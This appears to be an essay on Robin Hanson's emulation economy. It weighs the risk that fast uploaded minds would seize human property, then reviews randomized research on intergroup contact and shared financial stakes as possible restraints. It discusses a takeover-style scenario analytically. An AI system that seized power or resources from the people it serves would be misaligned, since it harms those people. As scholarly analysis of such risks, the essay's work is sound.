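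A copy could take the call while the original stayed fast. But Hanson's main scenario does not include merging minds, so the original would not get the copy's memories. After the call, the copy would have to end or live on as a separate person, six weeks out of date. Either way, the original would know the human only from the copy's report.

Humans would also have little time to get used to emulations. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests that the em era, the period in which emulations dominate the economy, may last only a year or two before something stranger follows. He expects humans to adapt only modestly in that time. People who are slow to trust newcomers might still be wary of emulations after a thousand years had passed for the emulations themselves.

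### Retaliation that arrives years later

If emulations seize human property and humans take a day to respond, 2.7 years pass for the emulations. If a human parliament debates for a month, the delay is 83 years, and whoever ordered the seizure may have retired. These delays raise the chance that an attack succeeds and lower its cost in the attack-or-trade inequality, because the attackers have years to prepare for each human move.

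The delay before punishment helps attackers mainly through what they can do before the response comes. The postponement itself matters less. If money doubles every month, a fine due tomorrow is only about 2% cheaper than the same fine today.

Emulations would still be unable to speed up physical transport. A lorry trip that takes a day would last 2.7 years for them, and Hanson expects humans to live far from the emulations' cities. Physical violence against humans would therefore be slow, while changing the owner's name in a share register would be quick. A large speed difference thus makes expropriation by law much easier than expropriation by force. A generation of emulations might grow up with such a law before a human learned of it.

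Ordinary legal protections would also need rewriting. If emulations run a thousand times faster than humans, a thirty-day deadline to contest a seizure gives a human owner only 43 minutes when the court counts days as emulations experience them. If the court counts calendar days instead, the emulations experience an 82-year wait for the case to begin. Humans would probably have to hire emulations as lawyers and guards, and trust them to act without asking first.

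Humans could instead build machines that retaliate automatically, but a machine fast enough to be useful would act before any human could check whether the alarm was false. So deterrence would depend mostly on what other emulations were willing to do for humans.

### What next year's trade is worth

Trade restrains an attacker only if the attacker values future gains today. Hanson uses a doubling time of one month for the emulations' economy. If the interest rate matches that growth, one unit invested today doubles twelve times in a year to become 4,096 units, so one unit due in a year is worth 1/4,096 today. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human would experience that year as 1,000 years, so the rate would seem tiny to it, at about 0.83% per subjective year.

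Interest usually does rise with growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, give the standard equation

r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future simply because it is later, σ is how much they care about smoothing their consumption over time, and g is growth. People who expect to be much richer next year would rather borrow than save, so lenders can charge more. This reason is weak in Hanson's economy, where growth comes mostly from a larger population and the typical emulation stays poor. Hanson gave a better one in 1994, which is that interest rates should keep up with the rate at which fast uploads can increase wealth. If a new rack of hardware pays for a second rack within a month, nobody will lend for much less.

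High interest makes a fixed yearly gain worth very little today. In the earlier example, emulations gained 20 a year from trade with humans, which was worth 400 at 5% interest. If money doubles every month, the same 20 a year, arriving steadily forever, is worth about 2.4. An attack worth 350 would then be far more profitable than trade.

If gains from trade grow as fast as the economy, each month's gain is worth as much today as the last month's. A gain that starts at 20 a year is then worth about 1.67 for every month that trade continues. Over a two-year em era that comes to 40, much less than the attack's 350, and trade would have to last 17 and a half years to match it. If owners spend part of their returns, interest will be higher than growth, and later gains will be worth less today than earlier ones.

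Human work is likely to provide the fixed kind of gain, because the number of hours humans can work hardly changes in a year. That gain could keep up with growth only if emulations paid twice as much for those hours every month. The return on human-owned capital would grow on its own, but emulations could keep that return by seizing the capital. Fast growth therefore weakens the protection humans get from trading their work without reducing the temptation to seize their capital.

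All this depends more on the growth forecast than on speed. Hanson doubts that running faster would add much to growth. He bases his forecast that the economy would double monthly on how quickly factories could duplicate themselves and on how much growth accelerated when farming and then industry arrived. Caplan calls this the book's "single craziest claim", since zoning, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would get in the way. He says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson answers that people could have said the same before earlier accelerations. If Caplan is right and interest stays at a few per cent per clock year, a fixed gain from trade would keep most of its value for years.

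Speed could still matter if emulations are impatient. An emulation that discounted the future by 2% per subjective year would value a payment due in one clock year at about one 400-millionth of its face value. Hanson noted in 1994 that fast uploads would find a given interest rate less attractive and that slower people would be more tempted to save. Competition would favour patient emulations, so this difference in patience might not last. While it lasted, impatient emulations would tend to borrow from humans, and the debts would give them another reason to rob their creditors.

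### Caplan's forty per cent

Caplan argued in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016) that emulations' speed would give them more time to reconsider their bargain with humans. They would experience "millennia" in one human year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%. He thought humans alive at the start would see their dominance end "with fire and blood".

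Hanson replied that he had offered a hope and no guarantees. His reply covered only the year or two of the em era, and he could say little about what might happen afterwards even if humans survived it. "Never mind 'guarantees,'" Caplan wrote on Econlib, and he asked whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why. In a later post, *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson listed three substantive objections from Caplan's critique but did not include this one.

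Caplan himself doesn't expect the disaster, because he thinks employers would copy only the most docile people, who would own nothing and pose no threat. He thinks the 40% follows from Hanson's view that emulations would be much like other people. Hanson answers that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, so the risk remains an open question under Hanson's own assumptions.

The arithmetic is easy to check. If each generation has a chance p of expropriating humans, the chance that at least one of n generations does it is

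1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.5%, this reaches 40% after about 102 generations. But 1,000 subjective years at 25 years a generation is only 40 generations, which gives about 18%. To fit 102 generations into a clock year, emulations would have to run about 2,550 times as fast as humans. That is within Hanson's range, so Caplan's figure is possible, though high for the typical case. In his rejoinder, Caplan goes further, claiming that humans are "likely to be wiped out" within a year. Even 40% would not make that likely, and humans could lose their property without being wiped out.

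Even after this correction, the risk to humans adds up quickly. If it stays at 18% a year, the cumulative chance is about 33% after two years and 86% after ten. At that rate, a person who was thirty when the em era began would have almost no chance of reaching sixty with their property intact, if the era lasted that long.

A "generation" is an imprecise unit here, because emulations don't grow old and die on a human schedule. If a generation is a working career of a century, a clock year contains ten of them and the risk is about 5%. Some causes of conflict might not depend on subjective time. If the danger came each time the economy outgrew its institutions, and each doubling of the economy carried a 0.5% risk, twelve doublings a year would bring the annual risk to about 6%.

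### Would the risk stay the same?

A generation that inherits a law usually keeps it, partly because its own property depends on it, so Caplan's 40% is unrealistic in assuming that every generation independently faces the same odds. Old emulations could also remain available for advice long after they retired. Emulations might see less upheaval in a lifetime than people do today. Hanson expects their world to feel more stable than ours because their economy would double every 83 subjective years, whereas the industrial economy has doubled about every 15.

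Suppose the risk that humans are robbed starts at 0.5% per generation and falls by 5% each generation. The chance that they are robbed in the first 40 generations is then about 8%, and it stays below 10% no matter how many generations follow. If the risk instead grows by 5% each generation, the chance over the first 40 is about 46%. We could learn almost nothing from the first generation about whether the risk is falling or growing.

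Caplan thinks the risk would probably rise. In an Econlib post, he argues that emulations would develop a "radically separate identity and social network" within a few of their own generations, which could lead to ugly conflict and even genocide. Hanson's forecast gives this some support, since he expects a division between emulations who remember the human era and those who don't. Those who remember it could dwindle within weeks, and the others might care little about promises made to living human relatives.

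Generations could also resemble each other in ways that nobody can observe at the start. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the emulations' institutions are sound and will never permit expropriation, and a 10% chance that they are weak and each generation has a 5% chance of robbing humans. The first generation's overall risk is 0.5%, just as Caplan supposed, but the risk over 40 generations is about 9%, half of what independent draws would give. Forty peaceful generations would also be good news, because they would cut the chance that the institutions are weak from 10% to about 1.4%. (They would be much weaker evidence if emulations were only waiting for humans to stop being useful.)

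Nobody has a good way to estimate the 0.5%, but Caplan's argument shows that a risk too small to notice in a human lifetime could become serious within a few years. For peace with emulations to last, the risk of conflict would have to fall over time.

### Slow emulations as go-betweens

Some emulations could run at human speed, work alongside humans and carry news between them and the faster emulations. This would be cheap, because an emulation at human speed costs about a thousandth as much to run as a typical one. A companion for each of eight billion humans would cost as much to run as eight million typical emulations, and Hanson expects many billions of typical emulations.

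The go-betweens themselves would bear a greater burden. One that works an eight-hour shift with humans returns to companions who have lived eleven months without it, and one that stays a week returns to companions who have lived 19 years. Hanson expects any emulation slower than the typical speed to see jobs change before its career ends, so a go-between that stayed long enough to know humans well would have trouble returning to its old work.

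A chain of go-betweens could reduce the strain. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* describes a population so varied in speed that some emulations live whole lives while others are starting a single thought. Hanson expects emulations to cluster into speed classes, each about eight times faster than the one below. Emulations at 8 times human speed could talk to humans, those at 64 times could talk to the first group, and those at 512 times could pass the news to the fast majority. At each link, an hour for the slower party is a working day for the faster one. But most emulations would then know humans only third-hand. Even if people become less prejudiced when a friend befriends an outsider, the effect may not survive so many steps.

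Retired emulations might be more willing to keep in contact with humans. If workers retire to human speed after a full century-long career, each job produces about ten retirees in a clock year, and running all ten costs about 1% as much as running the current worker. Retirees would have time to talk to humans and would remember the fast world, though their knowledge of it would go out of date within hours. They would also live on savings, as humans would, and a collapse of the emulations' legal system could ruin or kill both groups.

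Slow emulations would have a harder time gaining influence, since speed marks status. But Hanson thinks others will see them as taking a longer view and will trust a few of them to manage capital for distant payoffs. If such managers controlled much of the emulations' wealth, a promise made to humans one clock year earlier would be only a year old to the managers deciding whether to keep it. However, Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly and votes weighted by speed might work better. If everyone's votes were weighted this way, eight billion humans and eight billion slow companions would together have as many votes as sixteen million typical emulations.

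## Randomized experiments on contact and on shared financial stakes

Paying slow emulations to keep in touch with humans makes sense only if getting to know humans makes emulations less hostile to them. People with friends in another ethnic or religious group are usually less prejudiced against it, but the friendships may not be the reason, since tolerant people are more willing to make such friends.

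Suppose half of a population is tolerant, and 80% of tolerant people but only 20% of prejudiced people have a friend in the other group. Then 80% of the people with such a friend are tolerant, compared with 20% of the people without one, even if friendship has never changed anyone's mind. A survey of emulations would have the same problem. The emulations that slowed down every week to call a human would mostly be ones that already liked humans, so we could not tell from their warmth what would happen if every emulation had to make the calls.

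Researchers can solve this by randomly assigning people to mixed teams or to teams of their own kind. Both kinds of team then start with about the same share of tolerant people, so if they later differ by more than luck can explain, the difference must come from the type of team.

### The estimates shrank as the methods improved

The best-known evidence for the contact hypothesis is Pettigrew and Tropp's (2006) *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory*. They combined 515 studies, covering about 250,000 people in 38 countries, and found that people with more contact were usually less prejudiced. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, gives their average effect as 0.43σ, where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ on the outcome measured. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, σ is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.43σ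 would raise the friendlier answer from 50% to 71.5%.

Pettigrew and Tropp also concluded that better attitudes toward the people met typically extended to their whole group, that the more rigorous studies found larger effects, and that Allport's conditions helped but were not essential. If they are right, Hanson's advice to mix emulations with humans looks good, because even mixing that fell short of Allport's conditions would make emulations friendlier to humans in general.

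But few of the 515 studies assigned people to contact at random. Paluck, Green and Green (2019) report in *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* that 71% were surveys of people's contacts and attitudes. Another 24% compared people who had gone through a programme with people who had not, without random assignment. Only 5% were experiments, and just eight of those measured outcomes a day or more after the contact.

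Paluck, Green and Green added newer work and found 27 randomized experiments. Contact reduced prejudice in 24 of them, and the average effect was 0.39σ, close to the older figure. However, the larger experiments tended to find smaller effects. Small experiments depend heavily on luck, and if researchers publish only the lucky results, the published average will be too high. When Paluck, Green and Green extended the trend to an experiment of infinite size, they estimated an effect of −0.014σ, with an uncertainty range of −0.46σ to 0.43σ.

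Three of the experiments had a pre-analysis plan, a document in which researchers commit to particular outcomes and calculations before they see the results. Without one, a researcher who measures twenty attitudes can write mainly about the two that improved. The three experiments with plans had an average effect of 0.016 standard deviations, and the rest averaged 0.451. Three experiments are too few to settle the matter, but the gap is very large.

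Lowe searched public registries for every contact experiment that researchers had registered in advance, and found results for 41 of the 53 that qualified. Those 41 covered 39,623 participants in 23 countries, and only three of them were among the 27 experiments in the earlier review. He counted only the outcomes that the researchers had named beforehand as the main ones. With these rules, small experiments no longer had larger effects than big ones, so he had probably removed most of the bias.

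Lowe found that contact alone had an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations (σ), which would move an evenly divided yes-or-no question from 50% to 54%. In these comparisons, people in mixed and unmixed groups typically did the same activity. The average was 0.13σ for programmes that combined contact with something else, such as job training, and compared participants with people who got nothing. Lowe expects about three-quarters of future programmes to have a positive effect. For contact alone, he puts the likely range at roughly −0.2σ to 0.35σ, so a particular programme could do real good or make things somewhat worse.

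Clochard (2026) is more optimistic in *Reducing Prejudice*, which finds an average effect of 0.29σ across 209 outcomes from 61 experiments on face-to-face contact. One correction for missing studies reduces this to 0.24σ, and a harsher correction for selective reporting reduces it to 0.17σ. The experiments registered in advance give 0.15σ on their own. Even this is higher than Lowe's figure for contact alone, partly because Clochard includes bundled programmes and counts all the main outcomes in each paper, whether or not the researchers had named them in advance. When Lowe applied his own rules to 13 experiments from an earlier version of Clochard's review, the average fell from 0.12σ to 0.04σ.

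| Review | Evidence | Average effect | A 50% answer becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly not randomized | 0.43σ | 71.5% |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 experiments | 0.39σ | 69.5% |
| Paluck, Green and Green | The 3 with pre-analysis plans | 0.016σ | 50.8% |
| Clochard | 61 experiments | 0.29σ | 64.6% |
| Clochard | The registered experiments only | 0.15σ | 57.6% |
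| Lowe | Registered experiments, bundled programmes | 0.13σ | 56.5% |
| Lowe | Registered experiments, contact alone | 0.08σ | 54% |

Lowe's figures are probably the best guide to how well a new programme would work. Contact seems to help a little on average, but much less than psychologists believed in 2006.

A small effect could still matter in a close vote. If 52% of emulations favoured a law to seize human property, a four-point drop in support would defeat it, though the law would still pass if support started at 60%. A small effect would also do little to stop a plot by extremists. Suppose hostility to humans follows a bell curve, and only emulations at least two standard deviations more hostile than average would join an attack. A billion emulations would then include about 22.8 million potential attackers. If contact made every emulation 0.08 standard deviations friendlier, about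 18.8 million would remain.

Adults may also respond less to contact than students do. Paluck, Green and Green found no experiments on contact between races or ethnic groups that included participants over 25, and the effects in Clochard's newer collection are smaller for people over that age. Hanson expects most working emulations to be subjectively old, so they might be harder to influence than the average participant.

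The effect of contact may also depend on who the prejudice is against. In Paluck, Green and Green's review, contact had much larger effects on attitudes towards people with disabilities, and without those experiments the average effect fell to 0.20 standard deviations. Clochard found no clear pattern of this kind. If the difference is real, it might help humans a little, since emulations could come to see humans as slow and dependent rather than as rivals. But people can feel kindly towards someone they see as dependent and still take control of that person's money.

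### Do better conditions help?

Allport never claimed that all contact would work, so Lowe tested whether badly designed contact could explain these small averages. The 14 in-person experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions had a slightly smaller average effect than the experiments overall. Experiments that met the conditions and lasted at least four hours averaged about 0.05σ.

Some of these experiments were intensive. In Hungarian schools, researchers randomized the seating charts, so that some children spent several hundred hours next to a classmate from another ethnic group. Even with more than two thousand pupils, they could not detect any change in discrimination or friendship. In Norway, researchers randomly assigned army recruits to rooms for eight weeks of boot camp, where everyone had the same rank and depended on each other to finish the work. Recruits who shared a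 room with ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to think immigrants made Norway a better place to live. Men who shared rooms with women became more egalitarian, but the effect had disappeared six months later.

This comparison doesn't prove the conditions are useless, because a boot camp differs from a ten-minute chat in many ways besides Allport's conditions, and any of those differences could hide a benefit. Researchers can learn more by varying only one condition, and when they do, that condition usually helps.

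Lowe describes an experiment in Mexico in which Greene and colleagues had supporters of rival parties work together on a ten-minute task. They told some pairs that both partners' answers would count equally towards a reward, and others that only one partner's answers would count. Both kinds of contact made people more tolerant at first, but only the effect of equal-status contact lasted. If emulations react the same way, an emulation might feel friendlier after a pleasant meeting with a human it didn't respect, but only for a while.

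In a factory in West Bengal, Arkadev Ghosh assigned Hindu workers either to all-Hindu teams or to teams with Muslims. Mixing improved Hindus' attitudes only in jobs that needed constant coordination, such as assembly-line work. Those were also the jobs where mixing made teams less productive. This is awkward for Hanson's proposal, because employers in a highly competitive economy would avoid mixed teams in the very jobs where mixing improved attitudes. Adding a human who thinks a thousand times more slowly than the emulations would reduce a team's productivity far more than religious mixing did in West Bengal.

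Common goals are a puzzling exception in Clochard's results. He had online participants rate how well each of his 61 experiments met Allport's conditions, and the experiments that scored higher on common goals had smaller effects. He suggests that because the scores ranged only from 43 to 86 out of 100, the set may not have included any experiment where the groups truly lacked common goals. Lowe's experiment with cricket teams is better evidence because it varied the goals directly. So Allport's conditions probably do help, but meeting all of them doesn't guarantee a large effect.

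### Football, computer classes and cricket

Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, studied Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. Many of them believed their Muslim neighbours had helped the group. She recruited 42 amateur Christian football teams for two-month leagues and added three players to each, choosing by lottery which teams got Muslims and which got Christians of about the same skill. The Muslims had also fled the Islamic State, and she kept them to about a quarter of each mixed team so that the Christians would feel comfortable.

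The Christians with Muslim teammates became friendlier to Muslims in the league. They were 26 percentage points more likely than other Christians to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more likely to be willing to join a mixed team the next season. Six months after the leagues ended, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims every week.

Mousa then tested how the Christian players treated Muslims they hadn't met. She gave every player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city a 40-minute drive away, and invited the players and their families to a mixed dinner. She also let them give their $1 survey payment either to a church or to a charity that helped both religions. She detected no difference on any of these measures between players from mixed teams and players from all-Christian teams. Playing with Muslims also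 did not make Christians more comfortable with Muslim neighbours or less likely to blame Muslim civilians for what had happened to them, though it did strengthen their belief that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary.

The difference may arise partly because voting for someone else to win a prize requires no sacrifice, while a trip to Mosul takes time and petrol and might be frightening. Emulations who left human property alone when they could safely take it would be making a large sacrifice for strangers, which is closer to the trip than to the vote.

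*Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?* (Scacco and Warren, 2018) describes an experiment in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of deadly riots between Christians and Muslims. The researchers drew a random sample of 849 young Christian and Muslim men and offered some of them sixteen weeks of computer classes. A lottery decided who got a place, whether each student's class was mixed or all of one religion, and the religion of his learning partner. The classes included no lessons about peace, so students had less reason to give answers they thought the researchers wanted.

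After the course, men from mixed classes were as prejudiced as before. But they discriminated less than men from single-religion classes in two games with real money, one about sharing it with another person and one about destroying it. This suggests that contact can change how people act toward a group without changing what they say about it, which is encouraging if we care more about hostility than about prejudice.

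However, the men in mixed classes hardly discriminated less than men who took no course. Men in single-religion classes discriminated more than those who took no course, and this accounts for most of the gap between the two kinds of class. Lowe explains that the men in single-religion classes had become more generous to everyone, but especially to men of their own religion. Their months together seem to have strengthened loyalty to their own group.

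Emulations might have the same problem in a stronger form. Hanson expects many of them to begin, work and retire with the same team, so they would have decades to become loyal to each other. But the Kaduna result may not be typical. In the five registered experiments that allow this comparison, Lowe finds that time spent only with one's own group had an average effect of 0.03σ in the friendly direction, and the true effect could easily be zero.

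Lowe's own experiment, published in 2021, used cricket leagues in India to compare cooperation with rivalry. He randomly assigned men to single-caste or mixed-caste teams and randomly chose which teams played each other, so some men met other castes mainly as teammates and others mainly as opponents. Having teammates from other castes clearly improved how the men behaved towards those castes. Having opponents from other castes appeared to worsen their behavior, though his estimates were imprecise. He also paid some teams for their joint performance and others for each player's individual performance, and found that mixed-caste teams helped about equally under both schemes.

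A little competition within a shared project seems harmless, but meeting only as competitors may do harm. Humans and emulations would be competitors wherever they bid against each other for land and energy. Owning shares in the same power company would give them a common goal but little contact, because shareholders seldom meet.

### From friends to strangers

When Lowe's cricketers later chose players for another match, those from mixed teams picked about 50% more men of other castes. They also traded and made friends with some men of other castes who had not been on their team. These effects were weaker, though, and all the men lived in the same area and knew many of the same people. As with Mousa's footballers, their behaviour changed most towards the people they had met.

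Lowe tested how well the effects of contact generalize from the people met to their whole group by comparing outcomes within the same experiments. Effects on the treatment of the whole group were 0.14σ to 0.2σ smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people met. The comparison relies on only six experiments with contact alone and six with bundled programmes. Clochard averages across many more outcomes and finds a positive effect for the whole group, only slightly smaller than the effect for the people met. But just 29 of his 209 outcomes concern the people met, and most experiments didn't measure both kinds. Lowe's comparison is more direct, so the effects seem likely to generalize only weakly, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

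Someone who likes one teammate may reasonably keep most of an old opinion about the teammate's group, because one pleasant person is weak evidence about millions. Or they may decide that the teammate is an exception and learn nothing about the group. Chakraborty and colleagues tried to separate depth of contact from breadth by having Hindus in India work for six days with either the same Muslim or a different Muslim each day. Those who kept one partner formed more social and economic ties. Only those who had six partners changed their beliefs about Muslims in general, and neither group changed its behaviour towards Muslims in general.

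An emulation with a beloved human sister would have deep contact with one human, but to get broad contact as well, it would have to keep slowing down for strangers. A human who gets to know one emulation learns a great deal about its recent copies, because they have nearly the same character, but an emulation who gets to know one human learns much less about the other eight billion. Humans might therefore come to trust emulations more readily than emulations come to trust humans, although emulations' trust in humans would be more useful for keeping them friendly.

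If affection mostly extends only to people one has met, friendships might protect an emulation's own human friends without protecting other humans. An emulation could vote to confiscate human property while still sending money to its human sister. Legislators could also exempt the relatives and friends of influential emulations, which would make such a law easier to pass by satisfying the emulations with the most personal reason to oppose it.

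Powerful emulations that protected their friends would protect everybody only if every human had such a friend. Few would if, as Hanson expects, most wages go to copies of about a thousand people. Even if each of those people had 1,000 human friends and relatives, with no overlap, they would know a million humans in total, or one in 8,000.

Direct argument may improve attitudes toward another group more than personal contact does. In Florida, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla had canvassers go door to door and ask people to think about transgender people's experiences. According to Lowe, these conversations increased tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, while having a transgender canvasser added at most about 0.1. In later experiments by the same researchers, the conversations had about half as large an effect, and meeting a member of the group had no effect or a slightly negative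 one. Emulations could have such conversations with each other at full speed, without a human present, but they could also use them to argue for taking human property.

### Short meetings between people of similar power

These experiments are very different from what Hanson has in mind. Half of the registered ones that Lowe reviewed involved no more than an hour of contact, and half had each participant meet only one member of the other group. Online contact had larger effects than contact in person, but most of the online experiments were about political parties. Longer programmes didn't do better on average. In Afghanistan, more than three hundred hours of job training alongside migrants did not change local people's attitudes or behaviour. However, researchers can't test family ties or childhood friendships by randomly assigning them. An emulation would start with such ties, which might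 restrain it more than any programme could.

Researchers also seldom measured violence or theft. Of Clochard's 209 outcomes, 152 are answers to survey questions and only 25 are things people did outside a laboratory game. Even a large experiment would have trouble detecting an effect on serious violence. If one man in 10,000 joined a riot each year, an experiment with 849 men would probably include no rioters that year, with or without contact.

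Grady and colleagues (2023), in *How contact can promote societal change amid conflict*, came closer to measuring violence. They worked in a part of Nigeria where farmers and pastoralists were killing each other over land use. According to Lowe, ten communities received an 18-month programme and five did not. Committees from both groups jointly spent about $27,000 on local projects such as boreholes, residents met to discuss the causes of the conflict, and community leaders got help with mediation. Afterwards, people in the ten communities reported better attitudes toward the other group and greater physical security, and more pastoralists came to the farmers' markets. Most residents had not taken part, so the change spread beyond the people who had met.

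Fifteen communities is a small sample, and nobody can tell which part of the programme helped. But the programme resembles Hanson's proposal more closely than a football league does, since the two groups managed money together and had somewhere to take their disputes. If it worked mainly through those arrangements, emulations who rarely met humans might still benefit from sharing institutions with them.

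None of the experiments involved a group that could take everything the other owned and be confident of getting away with it. But some groups were dominant, and a few of those reacted badly to contact. In Lebanon, Lebanese teenagers who had taken classes with Syrians were less prejudiced two weeks later but also less willing to attend an event about Syrian culture. At youth camps in West Bengal, Hindu boys with more Muslim teammates became less willing to play with a Muslim they didn't know. Overall, though, the camps improved relations compared with staying at home, perhaps because of lectures about a shared national identity. These bad reactions are exceptions, but emulations would be dominant by a much larger margin.

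### Israelis who traded shares

Contact experiments test whether people come to like each other. Testing Hanson's other restraint would require giving people a financial interest in peace. Jha and Shayo (2019) did something similar in *Valuing Peace*, shortly before Israel's March 2015 election. They recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters and randomly offered 1,036 of them financial assets worth $50 or $100. Some could trade Israeli shares or funds and others Palestinian ones, at real market prices, for up to seven weeks. The researchers gave them reasons to follow their assets and decide each week whether to buy or sell.

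The participants got no political messages. They answered questions about politics in separate surveys that they did not connect with the trading, so they had little reason to try to please the researchers. Jha and Shayo counted everyone who received an offer, including the roughly 200 who never took it up, because people who agree to trade may differ from those who refuse.

In the control group, 36% voted for parties on the right, which were sceptical of peace talks, and 25% for parties on the left, which wanted to restart them. The offer of assets reduced the vote for the right by 4 to 5 percentage points and raised the vote for the left by 4 to 6 points. The rise for the left is about 0.09 to 0.14 standard deviations, so a few weeks of trading changed votes about as much as contact usually changes attitudes. The effect on how people intended to vote lasted at least a year.

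Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing shared ownership, but the investors do not seem to have been protecting their investments, because the effect was at least as strong among participants whom Jha and Shayo had cashed out before election day. Trading seems to have changed what people knew and thought about. Traders followed financial news more closely, gave somewhat more weight to the economy relative to security, and expected larger economic gains from a peace agreement. The last two changes together explain about 30% of the increase in support for peace initiatives. Traders also became more willing to accept difficult concessions.

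The overall effects were similar whether people held Israeli or Palestinian assets. People with Palestinian assets were more likely to connect the assets' value with peace, but they were less engaged in trading, and Israeli shares happened to do better during those weeks. If owning part of the other side's economy restrained people, Palestinian assets should have had a larger effect. The experiment therefore gives little direct support to the idea that emulations would spare humans because they held shares in the same companies. But people had only $50 or $100 at stake, so the experiment could not show what they would do to protect their life savings.

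Emulations might learn less from trading than the Israeli participants did. Many of the participants were new to financial markets, but an emulated fund manager would already know how a war affects share prices.

What the Israelis learned also depended on conditions in Israel. Jha and Shayo cite earlier research showing that moves towards peace tend to raise both Israeli and Palestinian asset prices, and an estimate that a two-state solution would bring Israelis $123 billion and Palestinians $50 billion over ten years. People who followed markets could therefore see that they stood to gain from peace. Emulations who followed markets would become more protective of humans only if the price of their own shares fell whenever human property looked unsafe. If prices rose instead, because investors expected emulations to take over human assets cheaply and safely, emulations would learn to favour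 a takeover.

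## Studies of groups that live apart or hold unequal power

The people in these experiments met for a few hours a week, or for a few months at most, and then returned to their ordinary lives. Emulations in virtual habitats might spend almost all their time away from humans, and one side might come to hold far more power than the other. Researchers can't randomly impose either condition on people for years, so the evidence comes mostly from surveys, one huge resettlement programme and some very short experiments.

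### Many small groups or two large ones

In the 1980s, the Indonesian government moved two million migrants from different ethnic groups into hundreds of new communities. Some communities ended up with many small groups and others with a few large ones. *Unity in Diversity?* (Bazzi, Gaduh and colleagues, 2019) compared how well people had integrated, based on whether families spoke the national language at home, whether people married outside their own group, and what names they gave their children. People integrated more in communities with many small groups. Where there were a few large groups, people became more attached to their own ethnicity. Ethnic conflict and the supply of public goods followed similar patterns.

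Economists often describe this difference with two numbers. Let p be each group's share of the population. Fractionalization is the chance that two residents picked at random belong to different groups, or 1 − Σp². One common measure of polarization is 4Σp²(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1 when two groups each make up half the population. Here is what they give for some invented populations:

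| Population | Fractionalization | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal groups | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Two equal groups | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Half humans, half emulations in 1,000 equal copy families | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1% humans, 99% emulations as a single group | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Villagers whose group is a tenth of the village have to deal with outsiders to sell a crop or find a spouse, while those whose group is half the village can do both within their group and may hope that it will run the village. This probably helps explain the Indonesian result. If the result carries over to emulations, humans would be safer if emulations thought of themselves mainly as members of rival copy families rather than as emulations.

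By this measure, tension would be greatest when the two populations were about equal in size. Some research on schools fits this. According to Lowe, German pupils' bias towards their own group rises with the share of immigrant classmates until that share is about half, and then falls. The low polarization in the last row of the table means only that a tiny human minority would be too small to be a rival, not that it would be safe.

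Segregation within the Indonesian communities weakened these effects. When each group lived on its own street, people mixed less in communities with many small groups, but groups also did each other less harm in communities with a few large ones. Keeping humans and emulations apart might therefore prevent some conflict, but it might also prevent some friendships.

Other research is less reassuring about separation. *Intergroup attitudes and contact between Spanish and immigrant-background adolescents using network analysis* cites a study by Laurence and colleagues in which the size of the other group was related to people's attitudes only in more segregated communities. In those communities, once the other group passed a certain size, people felt more threatened and had worse contact with it. This looks more like the emulation case, because emulations would multiply quickly in places that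 humans seldom see. However, the study is weaker evidence than that from the Indonesian programme, since people who already dislike a group may choose to live away from it.

### Strangers on the platform

The first meetings between separated groups may make relations worse. Green's *Brief 12* describes an experiment that the political scientist Ryan Enos published in 2014. Enos chose nine railway stations in mostly white suburbs of Boston. At each station, he randomly picked one of two rush-hour trains that ran close together in time. For ten working days, a pair of native Spanish speakers waited on the platform for that train. They didn't know the experiment's purpose, and nobody had told them to talk to the other passengers.

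Commuters who took the chosen trains became more likely than the others to want less immigration, and less willing to let illegal immigrants without criminal records stay in the country. The effects were stronger among people who waited on the platform than in the whole sample, which included people who waited in their cars. The commuters did not become more conservative in general, so two quiet strangers seem to have changed their views on immigration specifically.

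Enos surveyed half of the commuters after three days and the other half after ten. The second half were still more hostile to immigration than commuters on the other trains, but less hostile than the first half had been. *Testing exclusionary attitudes toward immigrants*, from The Journalist's Resource, quotes his conclusion that long exposure "can mitigate initial negative reactions". That is plausible, but we can't know from two surveys a week apart whether the hostility would have disappeared or levelled off.

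The first emulations would remember being human, so humans would be familiar to them. Contact would be a greater shock for humans, and for later emulations who had never met a human. If an emulation ran at 1,000 times human speed, two weeks of its own time near a human visitor would be only 20 minutes for the visitor.

Separation might also do harm without reducing contact. In *The Effect of Segregation on Intergroup Relations*, Enos and Celaya told 285 people that they belonged to one of two "perceptual types", but had assigned the types at random. Everyone then sat in a waiting room for five minutes with a coloured folder that showed their type. In some sessions the two types sat mixed together, and in others each had its own side of the room. Everyone stayed silent in both arrangements, so separating the types did not reduce conversation between them.

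Afterwards, people from the divided rooms saw larger differences between the two types in physical traits such as height and social ones such as income and politics. Enos and Celaya also gave 101 of the participants $10 each and let them share it with one member of each type. Dividing the room shifted the gap between the two gifts by 40 cents in favour of the giver's own type. It did not make people think their own type was more intelligent or capable.

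The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 7 to 71 cents, and Enos and Celaya recruited fewer than half as many people as they had hoped. They expect lasting segregation between real groups to have much larger effects. That may be true, but an effect that appears within five minutes could also fade quickly.

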